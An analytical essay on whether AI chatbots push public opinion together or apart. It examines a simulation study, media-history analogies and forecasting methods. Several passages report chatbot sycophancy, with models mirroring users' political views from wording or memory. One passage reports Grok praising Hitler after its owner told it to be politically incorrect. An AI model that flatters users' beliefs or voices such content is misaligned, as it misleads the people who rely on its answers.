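Burn-Murdoch sorted past media much as Matthews had. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he grouped TikTok with the printing press as "democratising and polarising", and radio with television as media that gave elites and experts a monopoly. He then tested which group chatbots belong to, using a method that James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, describes in UnHerd (2026).

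1. Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, each of which was itself an LLM. He told half of them what to believe, based on survey data, and gave the other half no such instructions.
2. The simulated users discussed a range of political subjects with each of the main chatbots.
3. He then averaged each simulated user's initial opinion with the chatbot's response, giving the user's opinion a weight of 80 percent and the chatbot's 20 percent.

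The survey data came from the Cooperative Election Study, which asks Americans about policies and how they vote. The last step amounts to this formula:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Every chatbot moved the simulated users away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Burn-Murdoch also found that chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

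The formula itself accounts for part of the main result. In an invented example, one user is at −40 on a left–right scale and another is at 40, so they are 80 points apart. The chatbot's default answer is −10.

| How the chatbot answers | Its answers | Users' new opinions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both | −10 and −10 | −34 and 30 | 64 |
| Halfway towards each user | −25 and 15 | −37 and 35 | 72 |
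| Each user's own opinion | −40 and 40 | −40 and 40 | 80 |
| More extreme than each user | −60 and 60 | −44 and 44 | 88 |

The gap shrinks whenever the chatbot's answers are closer together than the users' opinions. Changing the 20 percent affects only how much it shrinks. The test therefore measured how much the chatbots' answers varied, and they varied less than the simulated users' opinions. That supports the argument that chatbots are a converging medium, but it doesn't show how much real people would change their minds.

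Rosen-Birch objects mainly to the 20 percent figure. Burn-Murdoch based it on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers told LLMs to argue for a position and measured how far British adults moved on a 100-point scale. The most advanced models moved people by roughly 9 to 12 points. If someone started at 50 and the model argued for 100, a 10-point move would cover 20 percent of the distance. But chatbots answering ordinary questions usually haven't been told to persuade anyone. The participants had also agreed to talk about politics with an AI, which many people never do.

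After a month, one model's effect had also faded to between 36 and 42 percent of its original size, so a weight of 20 percent would have fallen to 7 or 8 percent unless people kept going back to the chatbot. Rosen-Birch is therefore right that the study doesn't justify applying 20 percent to everyone.

Assuming that everyone gives a chatbot's answer the same weight can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer at −30 to both a moderate at −10 and a conservative at 40. If the moderate gives it a weight of 20 percent and the conservative ignores it, the moderate moves to −14 and the gap between them grows from 50 to 54. Chatbots could therefore polarize people while giving everyone the same answer, if only one side trusts them.

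Rosen-Birch also argues, less convincingly, that an LLM trying to convince another LLM is a poor model of how an LLM would convince a person. By his own account, the simulated users' changes of mind came from the formula, not from anything they said after the conversation.

From Arse to Elbow, a blog whose author discussed the test with Burn-Murdoch, concludes that the survey questions were chosen to bring out differences between Democrats and Republicans, so that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the movement away from the extremes was movement away from ordinary party positions. The blog also asks why opinions stayed in two camps instead of gathering in the middle. The formula explains this, because moving everyone a fifth of the way towards the same point brings the camps closer without merging them.

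### Flattery, memory and advertising

Of the objections, sycophancy worries Matthews most. Burn-Murdoch's formula can't show the harm critics fear, because it leaves users' opinions unchanged when a chatbot agrees with them. In the experiments behind Sunstein's warning about the internet, people who heard more arguments for their own side became more extreme.

Chatbots adapt their political answers to the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries and found that their positions shifted with the user's choice of words, assumptions and stated ideology. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT also adjusted its answers to political views in its custom instructions or its memory of earlier conversations, even on topics that seemed unrelated. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026)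 reports that the context built up in long conversations can lead an LLM to mirror the user's views. A simulated user with opinions taken from a survey has no such conversation history.

A chatbot's answers may not show its neutral position even when the user states no opinions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models' scores on political questionnaires partly reflect who the model infers is asking. Such inferences could also have affected the answers given to the half of Burn-Murdoch's users who had no assigned beliefs.

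So chatbots don't give everyone exactly the same answer. But a chatbot that moves halfway towards each user's view still gives two opponents answers that are closer together than their own views. Whether sycophancy prevents convergence or only slows it depends on how far the chatbot moves and whether its agreement makes people more extreme.

Matthews thinks severe sycophancy, in which a chatbot supports a user's delusions, probably affects a minority of users after very long conversations. He expects the threat of large payouts to encourage companies to train it out, though he admits he doesn't know. Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalization introduce biases, but thinks chatbots will still be more reliable than most sources people use now.

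In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin, a lead author of the persuasion study, compares chatbots with what they replace. He discusses a widely reported finding that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The humans in that comparison were mostly anonymous strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. A spouse or close friend might flatter users more than either the strangers or the chatbot. In politics, a mildly sycophantic chatbot could reduce polarization if it replaces a partisan feed and increase it if it replaces a network newscast. Talking to a chatbot may also reduce polarization less than talking to political opponents. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that organized public deliberations narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while conversations with LLMs had no clear effect on it.

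In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, William Brady, who led the Bluesky experiment, and the psychologist Eli Finkel expect advertising to make chatbots more sycophantic. They report that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and within six weeks was earning revenue from them at an annual rate of more than $100 million. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that a company that earns money from attention will gradually design its product around whatever keeps people coming back, and that people seldom return to a product in order to be contradicted.

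They conclude that the business model matters, not the technology, and mention that broadcast television also depended on advertising. But that example counts against their conclusion. The networks had to show every household the same newscast, so advertising gave them a reason to avoid a political slant. A chatbot can agree with a liberal and a conservative in separate conversations without offending either. Advertising therefore makes chatbots more like social media only to the extent that companies let them adapt to each user.

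Hanania (2026) doubts that there is much of a market for an AI that tells people what they want to hear, since people are influenced only if they believe they are getting the truth. This is a good reason to doubt there is much demand for a chatbot that advertises its bias, but it applies less to sycophancy, because a flattered user may simply think the chatbot is right.

### Whether owners can steer the answers

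Roper worries that people are exchanging newspaper owners for AI companies with no interest in challenging the powerful. If an owner can change a chatbot's politics at will, forecasters can learn little about its future politics from how moderate it is now.

In 2025 xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and within days it was praising Hitler and calling itself MechaHitler. The company had to reverse many of the changes. Hanania takes this as a sign that a model with a very distorted picture of politics can't remain useful for other things. He also points out that most people ignore politics when they shop. Even Republicans prefer Amazon's fast delivery to a conservative alternative, and he expects them to choose chatbots the same way.

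The Argument similarly suggests that Grok's political views are hard to change because so much of its training text is liberal. When The Argument's Kelsey Piper asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek the same 15 questions, all three expressed liberal values, even in languages whose speakers often don't share those values.

But smaller changes seem to work. According to The Argument, *The New York Times* found that Grok had moved right on government and the economy, though its answers on social questions still leaned left. Burn-Murdoch's test put Grok to the right of its rivals, and From Arse to Elbow observes that this matches its owner's preferences. A modest slant may be more useful to an owner than a large one, because the chatbot still works and users are less likely to notice.

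The effect on polarization would depend on who uses which chatbot. If conservatives chose Grok and liberals chose ChatGPT, the result could resemble cable news. If nearly everyone used the same chatbot, its owner could move most people in the same direction, which would be convergence under Matthews's definition, whatever the owner wanted them to believe. A single dominant chatbot is plausible, since ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users when The Argument's essay appeared.

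### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Convergence also doesn't imply accuracy, as Matthews acknowledges in his account of the networks. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), which makes a similar case for chatbots, concedes that the network era helped the American government "wage a barbaric war in the name of lies". Smith notes that the LLMs in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people with large amounts of information, much of which could be wrong.

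Expert opinion can also be out of date. In *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, Banjo (2026) describes asking a well-read friend for recent business books and receiving a list from Claude that began with Friedman's 2005 book *The World Is Flat*. She worries that chatbots will lead people back to the conventional wisdom of the recent past. One reading list is weak evidence, but a model trained mostly on older text could easily have this problem. From Arse to Elbow adds that some current fringe opinions will turn out to be right.

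Williams accepts that experts are sometimes wrong and that less variety of opinion could be dangerous, but he argues that expert opinion is still right more often than what people find on social media. Both points can be true, in which case chatbots would make the average belief more accurate while making the experts' own mistakes harder to correct. Shared training data makes this problem worse because ChatGPT and Claude may repeat the same mistake, as CBS and NBC could.

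### How print supports both sides

From Arse to Elbow objects to sorting media into types, calling it "crude technological determinism". On this view, governments and owners absorb each new medium into the existing power structure. A press was expensive and needed a skilled team, and in England the Stationers' Company soon had a monopoly. Radio, by contrast, was open to amateur broadcasters from the 1920s onwards. A commenter on Language Log also objects to grouping radio with television, because American radio was cheap enough to serve small audiences that television ignored.

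The same German radio network worked against the Nazis and then for them, which supports the charge of determinism. The charge applies more to Burn-Murdoch, who calls some media "fundamentally" polarizing, than to Williams. According to Hvylya, Williams claims only that chatbots will have an effect "at the margin". He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the media.

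Print can plausibly be classed as either dividing or centralizing. Matthews and Burn-Murdoch class it as dividing, mainly because of the Reformation. The Argument's essay also starts from print's reputation for dividing people, but then describes how it centralized English life. A London standard displaced many other varieties of English. After Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, whose libraries had produced and stored manuscripts, the book trade became concentrated in London, Oxford and Cambridge. The essay also mentions standardized law and record-keeping.

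People can get a chatbot to argue for almost anything, so chatbot output may be very diverse. The Argument's essay answers this objection by comparing chatbots with print, which also produced conflicting texts while a few institutions controlled production. It argues that AI companies and their shared training data now fill the role of those institutions. The essay thus reaches nearly the same prediction as Matthews, who predicts convergence by contrasting chatbots with print. Someone who expected chatbots to divide people could combine Matthews's history of print with the essay's comparison to support that view.

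The historical claims don't contradict each other, because one concerns religious belief across Europe and the other concerns language and administration within England.

### Markets, bureaucracies and libraries

Some researchers would look beyond the media for precedents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and with markets and bureaucracies, which summarize information too complex for anyone to grasp. A buyer can see from a price that something has become scarce without learning why. Government statistics reduce millions of lives to a few categories. Similarly, an LLM condenses an enormous amount of text into a model that can answer questions about it.

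All these summaries leave things out, and the omissions can do damage. Before 2008, central banks managed the economy using a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the financial crisis was building. Large models are less accurate about rare or new situations than about those common in their training data. A forecaster using this class would therefore ask whose knowledge the summary omits and whether it moves people towards the centre.

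Farrell and colleagues leave open whether large models will homogenize or fragment society, and point out that people had the same argument about earlier systems. The sociologist Max Weber feared that bureaucracy and markets would make life uniform, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would expose people to other ways of living and soften their conflicts. Large models could make life more uniform, as Weber feared, because they favour what is common. But developers could build systems in which models with different perspectives debate each other.

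This class adds cases that comparisons with media leave out, and draws attention to the institutions that limited the damage, such as deposit insurance and election law. But it doesn't supply a base rate for polarization. Markets and bureaucracies developed over centuries alongside everything else in modern life, so their effect on public belief would be even harder to estimate than that of print. The comparison doesn't depend on the paper's further claim, made in March 2025 about much weaker systems, that large models aren't intelligent agents.

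### A technology outside the historical range

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks AI could make collective epistemics much better or much worse than they have ever been. If that is right, no class of past technologies includes such an outcome, and Farrell and colleagues' comparison to markets is no better a guide than Matthews's comparison to television networks.

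Forethought reasons that better tools for thinking help people recognize and build still better ones, while worse tools make it harder to notice what has gone wrong. AI adds new feedback loops. Models write text that later models learn from, so errors can carry over. Early chatbots also shape what users expect, and therefore what companies can sell.

Two things limited such loops in the past. Spreading propaganda took human effort and willing accomplices, and people had time to learn to distrust a new kind of deception. Forethought argues that AI could replace the accomplices and change the information environment faster than people adapt. Its pessimistic scenario is that people withdraw into bubbles where AI systems filter nearly everything they see, while its optimistic scenario is that cheap tools for tracing claims to their sources make lying harder.

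Forethought doesn't say which direction is more likely, so its argument gives a forecaster a reason to widen the range of possible outcomes, but not to move the middle of it. It is difficult to judge how much to widen the range, because Forethought calls extreme outcomes "decently likely" without giving a probability. The argument matters more for distant forecasts than for near ones, since feedback loops need time to build up. Forethought also cites precedents of its own, using the Scientific Revolution as an example of good epistemics reinforcing themselves and cults as an example of bad epistemics doing the same.

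## How to test which analogy predicts outcomes

People who compare chatbots with network television or social media usually base the comparison on one or two shared features, such as ownership by a few companies. A shared feature helps a forecaster only if earlier media with that feature had similar effects. A forecaster can roughly check this by listing each medium's features, writing rules that link features to effects, and testing whether a rule predicts the effects of a medium that wasn't used to write it.

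### Comparing the media

| Medium | Cost of producing content | Producers | Who controls what people see | Audience choice | Personalised | Mainly displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print after 1517 | low per copy | many printers | printers, under many rulers | wide in some cities | no | manuscripts, sermons |
| Telegraph | high | news agencies | agencies and editors | narrow | no | news by post |
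| German radio, 1929–32 | high | regional companies | an anti-Nazi government | very narrow | no | newspapers |
| German radio from 1933 | high | one state system | the Nazi government | very narrow | no | newspapers |
| US network television | very high | three networks | owners and regulators | narrow | no | newspapers, radio |
| US cable | high | dozens of channels, later hundreds | channel owners | wide | no | network television |
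| Search engines | low | millions of websites | a few companies | wide | slightly | directories, libraries |
| Wikipedia | almost nothing | many volunteers | the volunteers | one article per subject | no | printed encyclopaedias |
| Social media | almost nothing | millions of users | a few companies | wide | yes | news sites, television |
| Chatbots | low per answer, very high per model | a few companies | the same companies | few products, any question | partly | search, websites, feeds |

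German radio has two rows because its controller changed in 1933, and American television has two because cable added channels. Splitting cases this way comes close to isolating one feature, whereas print and television differ in almost every feature. But the two halves aren't independent. German radio had the same audience in the same economic crisis before and after January 1933, so the pair adds less evidence than two unrelated media would.

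Writers who compare AI with earlier media usually skip the telegraph, search engines and Wikipedia. The telegraph was expensive and few companies ran it, but in the United States it carried the same Associated Press dispatches to newspapers that supported opposing parties. A few suppliers can therefore provide the content for many apparently separate producers, which would matter if most websites came to rely on the same two or three AI models. Search engines are the most similar to chatbots in how people use them, because people come to both with a question.

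Wikipedia is a useful test case because it has cheap publishing without the variety that usually accompanies it. Anyone can write for it at almost no cost, but contributors have to settle on one article per subject, which all readers of that language see. Wikipedia should therefore divide people if cheap publishing is what divides them, but bring them together if the cause is variety. To run this test, a forecaster would first need an estimate of Wikipedia's effect on the distance between people's beliefs, like Campante and Hojman's estimate for television and members of Congress.

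### Four rival rules

The table suggests at least four rules about when a new medium moves people apart:

1. when publishing is cheap enough for almost anyone;
2. when the medium offers more variety than the one it displaces;
3. when the people who control it favour an extreme or breakaway side;
4. when the audience can easily choose something else.

The first is close to the rule Matthews and Burn-Murdoch use. The second fits Campante and Hojman's explanation of network television, the third comes from the change in German radio, and the fourth comes from Prior's account of cable. To test them, a forecaster has to reduce each case to a row of yes-or-no answers.

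| Case | Cheap entry | More variety | Extreme or breakaway side | Wide choice | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print after 1517 | yes | yes | yes | yes | apart |
| German radio, 1929–32 | no | no | no | no | together |
| German radio from 1933 | no | no | yes | no | apart |
| US network television | no | no | no | no | together |
| US cable | no | yes | no | yes | apart |
| Social media in the US | yes | yes | no | yes | apart |

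Several of these codes are debatable. A printing press cost far more than most people could afford, and many cities had only one printer. Cable gets a "no" for favouring a side because partisan voting rose before Fox News existed, but someone studying the years after 1996 would code it "yes". Researchers still disagree about whether social media made Americans more polarised. The last column also mixes outcomes, since the evidence for print concerns religion, the evidence for German radio concerns votes and the treatment of Jews, and the evidence for network television concerns roll-call votes in Congress.

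Under the current coding, the variety rule and the choice rule each fit five of the six cases, and the other two rules each fit four. But the person who wrote the rules already knew how the cases had turned out, so a good fit is only weak evidence that a rule can predict outcomes.

### Leaving one case out

A fairer test is to set one case aside, learn from the other five and then predict the missing one. For example, we can test the entry-cost rule by holding out network television. Among the other expensive media, German radio before 1933 brought people together, but German radio from 1933 and cable moved them apart. A forecaster who had only these cases would wrongly expect network television to move people apart too.

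The table below gives the number of correct predictions when this is repeated for every case. If the remaining cases are evenly split, the rule makes no prediction and gets no credit. The last row shows the result of ignoring the features and predicting whichever outcome is more common among the remaining cases.

| Rule | Six cases | Nazi radio recoded as "together" | US network radio added |
|---|---|---|---|
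| Cheap entry | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| More variety | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| Extreme or breakaway side | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Wide choice | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 7 |
| Most common outcome | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 |

With the original six cases, no rule does better than ignoring the features and always answering "apart". The second column changes a single code. German radio counts as "apart" in the first column because the treatment of Jews came to differ more between cities where reception was better. But a coder could reasonably say that Nazi radio drew the country together behind a terrible idea, as Matthews's definition of a converging medium allows. The variety rule then gets everything right and the rule about the controller's side gets everything wrong. (The last row drops to zero because the outcomes are now three against three, so removing any case leaves a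 majority for the opposite answer.)

The third column keeps the original codes and adds American network radio in the 1930s, where areas with more exposure to network stations had less polarized representatives. Network radio was expensive, offered less variety than local newspapers and left listeners plenty of other stations. It is the weakest evidence of the seven cases, because the locations of network stations weren't accidental. Adding it raises the variety rule's correct predictions from three to six, and it is the only case where the variety rule and the choice rule predict different outcomes. Variety relative to the previous medium is therefore the most promising of the four rules, but a forecaster shouldn't put much weight on this ranking, because one doubtful case can change it.

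A more elaborate rule, which predicts division if a medium either adds variety or favours an extreme side, can fit all seven original codes. This is a sensible reading of the history, but only Nazi radio requires the second condition, because variety alone explains the other six cases. A forecaster working from those six would have had no reason to add that condition, and would have predicted that Nazi radio would bring people together. The elaborate rule has yet to predict a case that was not used to devise it.

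With so few cases, a feature can also fit perfectly by luck. Suppose a feature is unrelated to the outcome and is as likely to be present as absent in each of six cases. It has a 1 in 32 chance of sorting the cases perfectly by outcome, in one direction or the other. Someone who tries 20 such features has about a 47 percent chance of finding at least one that does, and the media in the table differ in far more than 20 ways.

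Knowing the outcomes in advance makes this worse, because it affects how people code the cases as well as which rules they choose. Nearly everyone who decides whether print was "cheap" already knows about the Reformation. One remedy is to have one group code the features and another code the outcomes, without telling either group which rules are being tested. This would help with less famous cases, such as Canadian television or the telegraph in a particular country, but not with print, because historians coding its features would still know about the Reformation.

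The rules disagree about chatbots. A leading model is extremely expensive to build, so the first rule predicts that chatbots will bring people together. The third does too, as long as the owners stay close to the centre. The second rule's prediction depends on whether chatbots replace a partisan feed or a network newscast. The fourth points towards division, because someone who dislikes an answer can ask again or open another chatbot. This method can't test personalisation, the feature that worries critics most, because social media is the only earlier mass medium that clearly had it. Holding out social media therefore leaves no cases to learn from.

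### The record of forecasting by analogy

Researchers have tested analogies on questions with more cases and clearer outcomes. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts, including an international water dispute and the occupation of a public building by a group that wanted public money. Some experts used only their judgement. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers.

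Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Experts who used the structured method were right 46 percent of the time, and those who could also think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. Working together didn't improve accuracy. The most accurate group may have known more to begin with, so other people who find a second analogy may not do as well. Even that group was wrong 40 percent of the time, and it was forecasting conflicts, which are much narrower than the future of public belief.

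A later study, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014), found a smaller benefit. In it, 55 experts forecast the results of two government schemes in an EU country, one that subsidized laptops for students and one that taught parents about internet safety. Experts who used a simplified version of structured analogies were 8.4 percent more accurate than those who used unaided judgement. Those who recalled two or three analogies seemed to do better than those who recalled one or none, and close analogies helped more than loose ones.

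In the same study, experts who revised their forecasts after seeing a summary of everyone else's improved by 27 percent. A group that met over dinner and compared analogies until its members agreed improved by 54.4 percent. The second result contradicts Green and Armstrong's finding about collaboration, but it comes from one group of five people answering five questions. The simplified method also left the final forecast to the experts, who could ignore their own analogies.

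*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that a larger reference class worked better for private-equity investments than a few analogies the investor already knew. Many executives use even fewer analogies. McKinsey Quarterly describes a studio head who forecast a film's revenue from a single earlier film.

Lovallo and colleagues forecast what films would earn by weighting past films by similarity. According to McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, people saw only a poster and a line or two of description, and rated how similar a new film was to each of 40 others. In a simplified example with two earlier films, if one that earned $100 million gets four-fifths of the weight and one that earned $20 million gets the rest, the forecast is $84 million. The study's method beat standard regression models.

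Similarity weighting would let a forecaster treat chatbots as partly like television and partly like social media. But the film forecasters had 40 cases with outcomes in dollars, so they could check whether films that seemed similar earned similar amounts. With half a dozen media, the similarity ratings would determine the forecast, and people would base those ratings on the features they already thought important.

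When data are plentiful, a forecaster can choose the reference class by its past accuracy. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) looks for a separate group of peers for each company, judging groups by how closely the sales growth forecasts based on them match what companies actually achieved. This comes as close as anything to solving the reference class problem, but it needs a long record of comparable forecasts, which nobody has for new media.

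### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

More evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteers that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015, its volunteers gave probabilities for 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a given date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) reports that the project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour and covered comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and several other principles. The training made forecasts 6 to 11 percent more accurate.

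In the final year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles they had used. Forecasts marked as using comparison classes averaged an error score of 0.17, on a scale adjusted for question difficulty where lower is better. Untrained forecasters averaged 0.49, and trained ones who ticked no box averaged 0.37. This is a correlation based on self-reports, and good forecasters may simply be more inclined to use base rates. Random assignment tested only the effect of the whole course.

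Questions about Russian missiles also have little in common with questions about AI. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) points out that most of the project's questions concerned events less than a year away, and that geopolitical events become much harder to predict five or ten years ahead. It still concludes that forecasters should use the outside view far more than comes naturally to them.

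Chang and colleagues also show that the choice of reference class matters less when all the candidates support the same conclusion. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that the country had programmes to make weapons of mass destruction. About 4 percent of the world's countries had nuclear weapons, while about 13 percent of all countries and 17 percent of those in the Middle East had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The highest of these base rates is more than four times the lowest, yet all three gave analysts reason to question their near-certainty. Print and network television lead to opposite forecasts, so the choice between them matters more.

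### Twenty-six false alarms

Green and Armstrong later used structured analogies to forecast the outcome of warnings about global warming. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) reports that a literature search and expert suggestions produced 71 possible analogies. Of these, 26 met three criteria: someone had predicted a human catastrophe from people's effects on the physical environment; experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the prediction; and there had been calls for strong action. The study coded all 26 predictions as wrong and the resulting policies as harmful in 20 of the 23 cases where governments acted. It forecast that the alarm over global warming would also do harm.

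The full list of cases in *Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong, 2014) makes the base rate of 26 out of 26 less convincing. It includes lead in petrol, second-hand smoke and CFCs, but lead from exhaust fumes did harm children's brains, second-hand smoke does cause lung cancer and heart disease, and CFCs did damage the ozone layer. Some entries also overlap, since three are predictions of famine from population growth, made in 1798, 1968 and 1972.

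The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the study's general approach but not its execution. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, he checked the two cases he knew about, power lines and radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses). The study had coded both predictions as wrong in direction, which would mean that breathing radon saves lives. As Gelman understood it, radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. He also doubted that either case was comparable to global warming, since both risks have clear limits.

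One commenter on Gelman's post recoded the radon warning as accurate and the policy's effect as uncertain. Another noticed that the study had coded none of the 26 alarms as accurate. Recoding lead, second-hand smoke, CFCs and radon as accurate would lower the share of false alarms from 100 to 85 percent.

The remaining 85 percent would still depend on how the researchers found their cases. They asked experts for situations involving "widespread alarm", and people seldom remember a correct warning as an alarm, just as they seldom call a justified fear of a new medium a panic. When governments heed a warning in time, as they did by banning CFCs, the disaster never comes, so the warning is easy to mistake for a false one. The study's formal procedure, with written criteria, codes and a mechanical rule for turning them into a forecast, didn't help because the criteria and codes had already determined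 the forecast.

In their 2014 chapter, Green and Armstrong also used a model that assumed no change to predict that global temperatures would stay within 0.5 degrees Celsius of the 2013 average throughout the century. Anyone can check this forecast against the satellite record they chose, from the University of Alabama in Huntsville. According to *2024 Sets New Record for Warmest Year In Satellite Era (Since 1979)* (2025), 2024 was 0.77 degrees above the record's 1991–2020 average. For the forecast to hold, 2013 would have to have been at least 0.27 degrees above that average, but the record's long-term trend would put a typical 2013 at about 0.1.

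*2024 was warmest year in the modern record for the globe* reports that the ten warmest years since 1850 all fell in the preceding decade, so 2024 was part of a trend. The failed forecast counts against the no-change model but not directly against the analogies, which the researchers used for a separate and vaguer forecast about harm. It does undermine their claim that the warnings were another false alarm.

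The same problem can arise with media. A search for "technologies that let ordinary people publish" will find print and social media but miss the broadcast networks, which a search for "technologies that a few companies controlled" would find. Searching for "new media" in general, and publishing a list of every case considered and rejected, would at least let critics see what the criteria had excluded. People who disagree about AI should also nominate the cases together, before anyone codes them.

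### Superforecasters and AI

Forecasters with good records on other questions haven't always forecast AI well. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI's progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI researchers did better overall but were far off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

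Todd doesn't show how the superforecasters reached their numbers, so we can't conclude that they relied too much on base rates from slower technologies. He does explain his own mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that, on the curve he was extrapolating, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. His first mistake resembles the reference class problem, because anyone who extends a trend has to decide where it starts.

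Other forecasters did well over part of the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

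Forecasts of AI's effects on belief have tended to fail in the opposite direction, by overestimating them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that reason in writing and then become agents. But the predicted surge of AI propaganda was less extensive than Kokotajlo feared, the internet didn't split into ideological camps as he expected, and he now says he was "probably just wrong" about AI persuasion changing people's politics.

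A forecaster can underestimate what AI systems will be able to do while overestimating how much people will react to them, so Todd's findings don't justify doubling every forecast about AI. One scenario is a small sample, and some of its predicted effects could still arrive late, but those effects are much closer to collective epistemics than benchmark scores are.

### Scoring analogies against new events

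Since the past offers so few usable cases, a better test is to have each analogy predict events that haven't happened yet. The main steps are:

1. Write down which feature of the old medium is supposed to matter, and how.
2. Choose events on which the analogies disagree, each with a population, a measure and a deadline.
3. Give each analogy's probability for every event, and add a simple benchmark such as 50 percent.
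4. Score the forecasts when the results arrive, and shift weight towards whichever analogy did better.

Supporters of each analogy should agree on its probabilities in advance, so that they can't disown them later. The probabilities below are invented.

| Event within two years | Network television | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| In a trial that gives whole towns free chatbot access, party supporters' views on a fixed list of issues move closer | 70% | 30% |
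| Chatbots give opposite answers to committed partisans on over a quarter of a fixed list of factual questions | 30% | 70% |
| Supporters of rival parties mostly use different chatbots | 30% | 70% |
| More people ask chatbots about politics than now | 95% | 95% |

The last event is useless as a test because both analogies imply the same probability for it. Many published forecasts have the same problem. If a supporter and a critic of an analogy both expect AI to "transform" public debate, that outcome wouldn't show which of them is right about the analogy.

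The tournaments scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no event, it is

score = 2 × (p − o)²

where p is the probability given to the event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event 70 percent scores 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5 either way.

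Reweighting uses the ratio of the two probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (first analogy's probability for what happened) / (second analogy's probability for what happened)

Suppose one analogy implies a 70 percent chance for every event on a list, another implies 30 percent, and a forecaster starts with even odds between them. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first analogy by 70/30, or about 2.3, and each event that doesn't happen divides them by the same amount. If the first analogy is right, nine independent events should produce 6.3 multiplications and 2.7 divisions on average, for a net of 3.6 multiplications. That would bring the odds to (70/30)^3.6, or roughly 20 to 1.

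Nine is an average, and luck matters a great deal with so few questions. Seven of the nine events must happen for the odds to pass 20 to 1, and there is only about a 46 percent chance of that. There is also about a 10 percent chance that four or fewer happen, which would leave the wrong analogy ahead. The test takes more questions when the analogies disagree less, about 150 if their probabilities are 55 and 45 percent instead of 70 and 30.

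The questions also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If nine American states hold elections on the same day, one national scandal could decide all nine results. Treating them as nine questions would move the odds to 21 to 1 or beyond when the evidence justified only 2.3 to 1. Questions about different countries, age groups and chatbots are more likely to be independent. Roth and Tolbert's method for comparing two models also requires many separate outcomes.

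Forecasters can combine analogies instead of choosing one. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several outside views at once and giving more weight to those that predict more reliably. At even odds, the two analogies in the example give a combined forecast of 50 percent for the next event. At 20 to 1, they give about 68 percent. Each outcome should have its own weights, since an analogy could be good at predicting what people know and useless for predicting whom they dislike.

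Writing the probabilities is the difficult part. An analogy with network television doesn't specify how likely each result is in a trial of chatbots in small towns, so somebody has to estimate that. AI forecasters could make this easier. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But testing an analogy requires estimating the probability of an event if that analogy is right, and Alexander lists such conditional questions among the field's remaining challenges.

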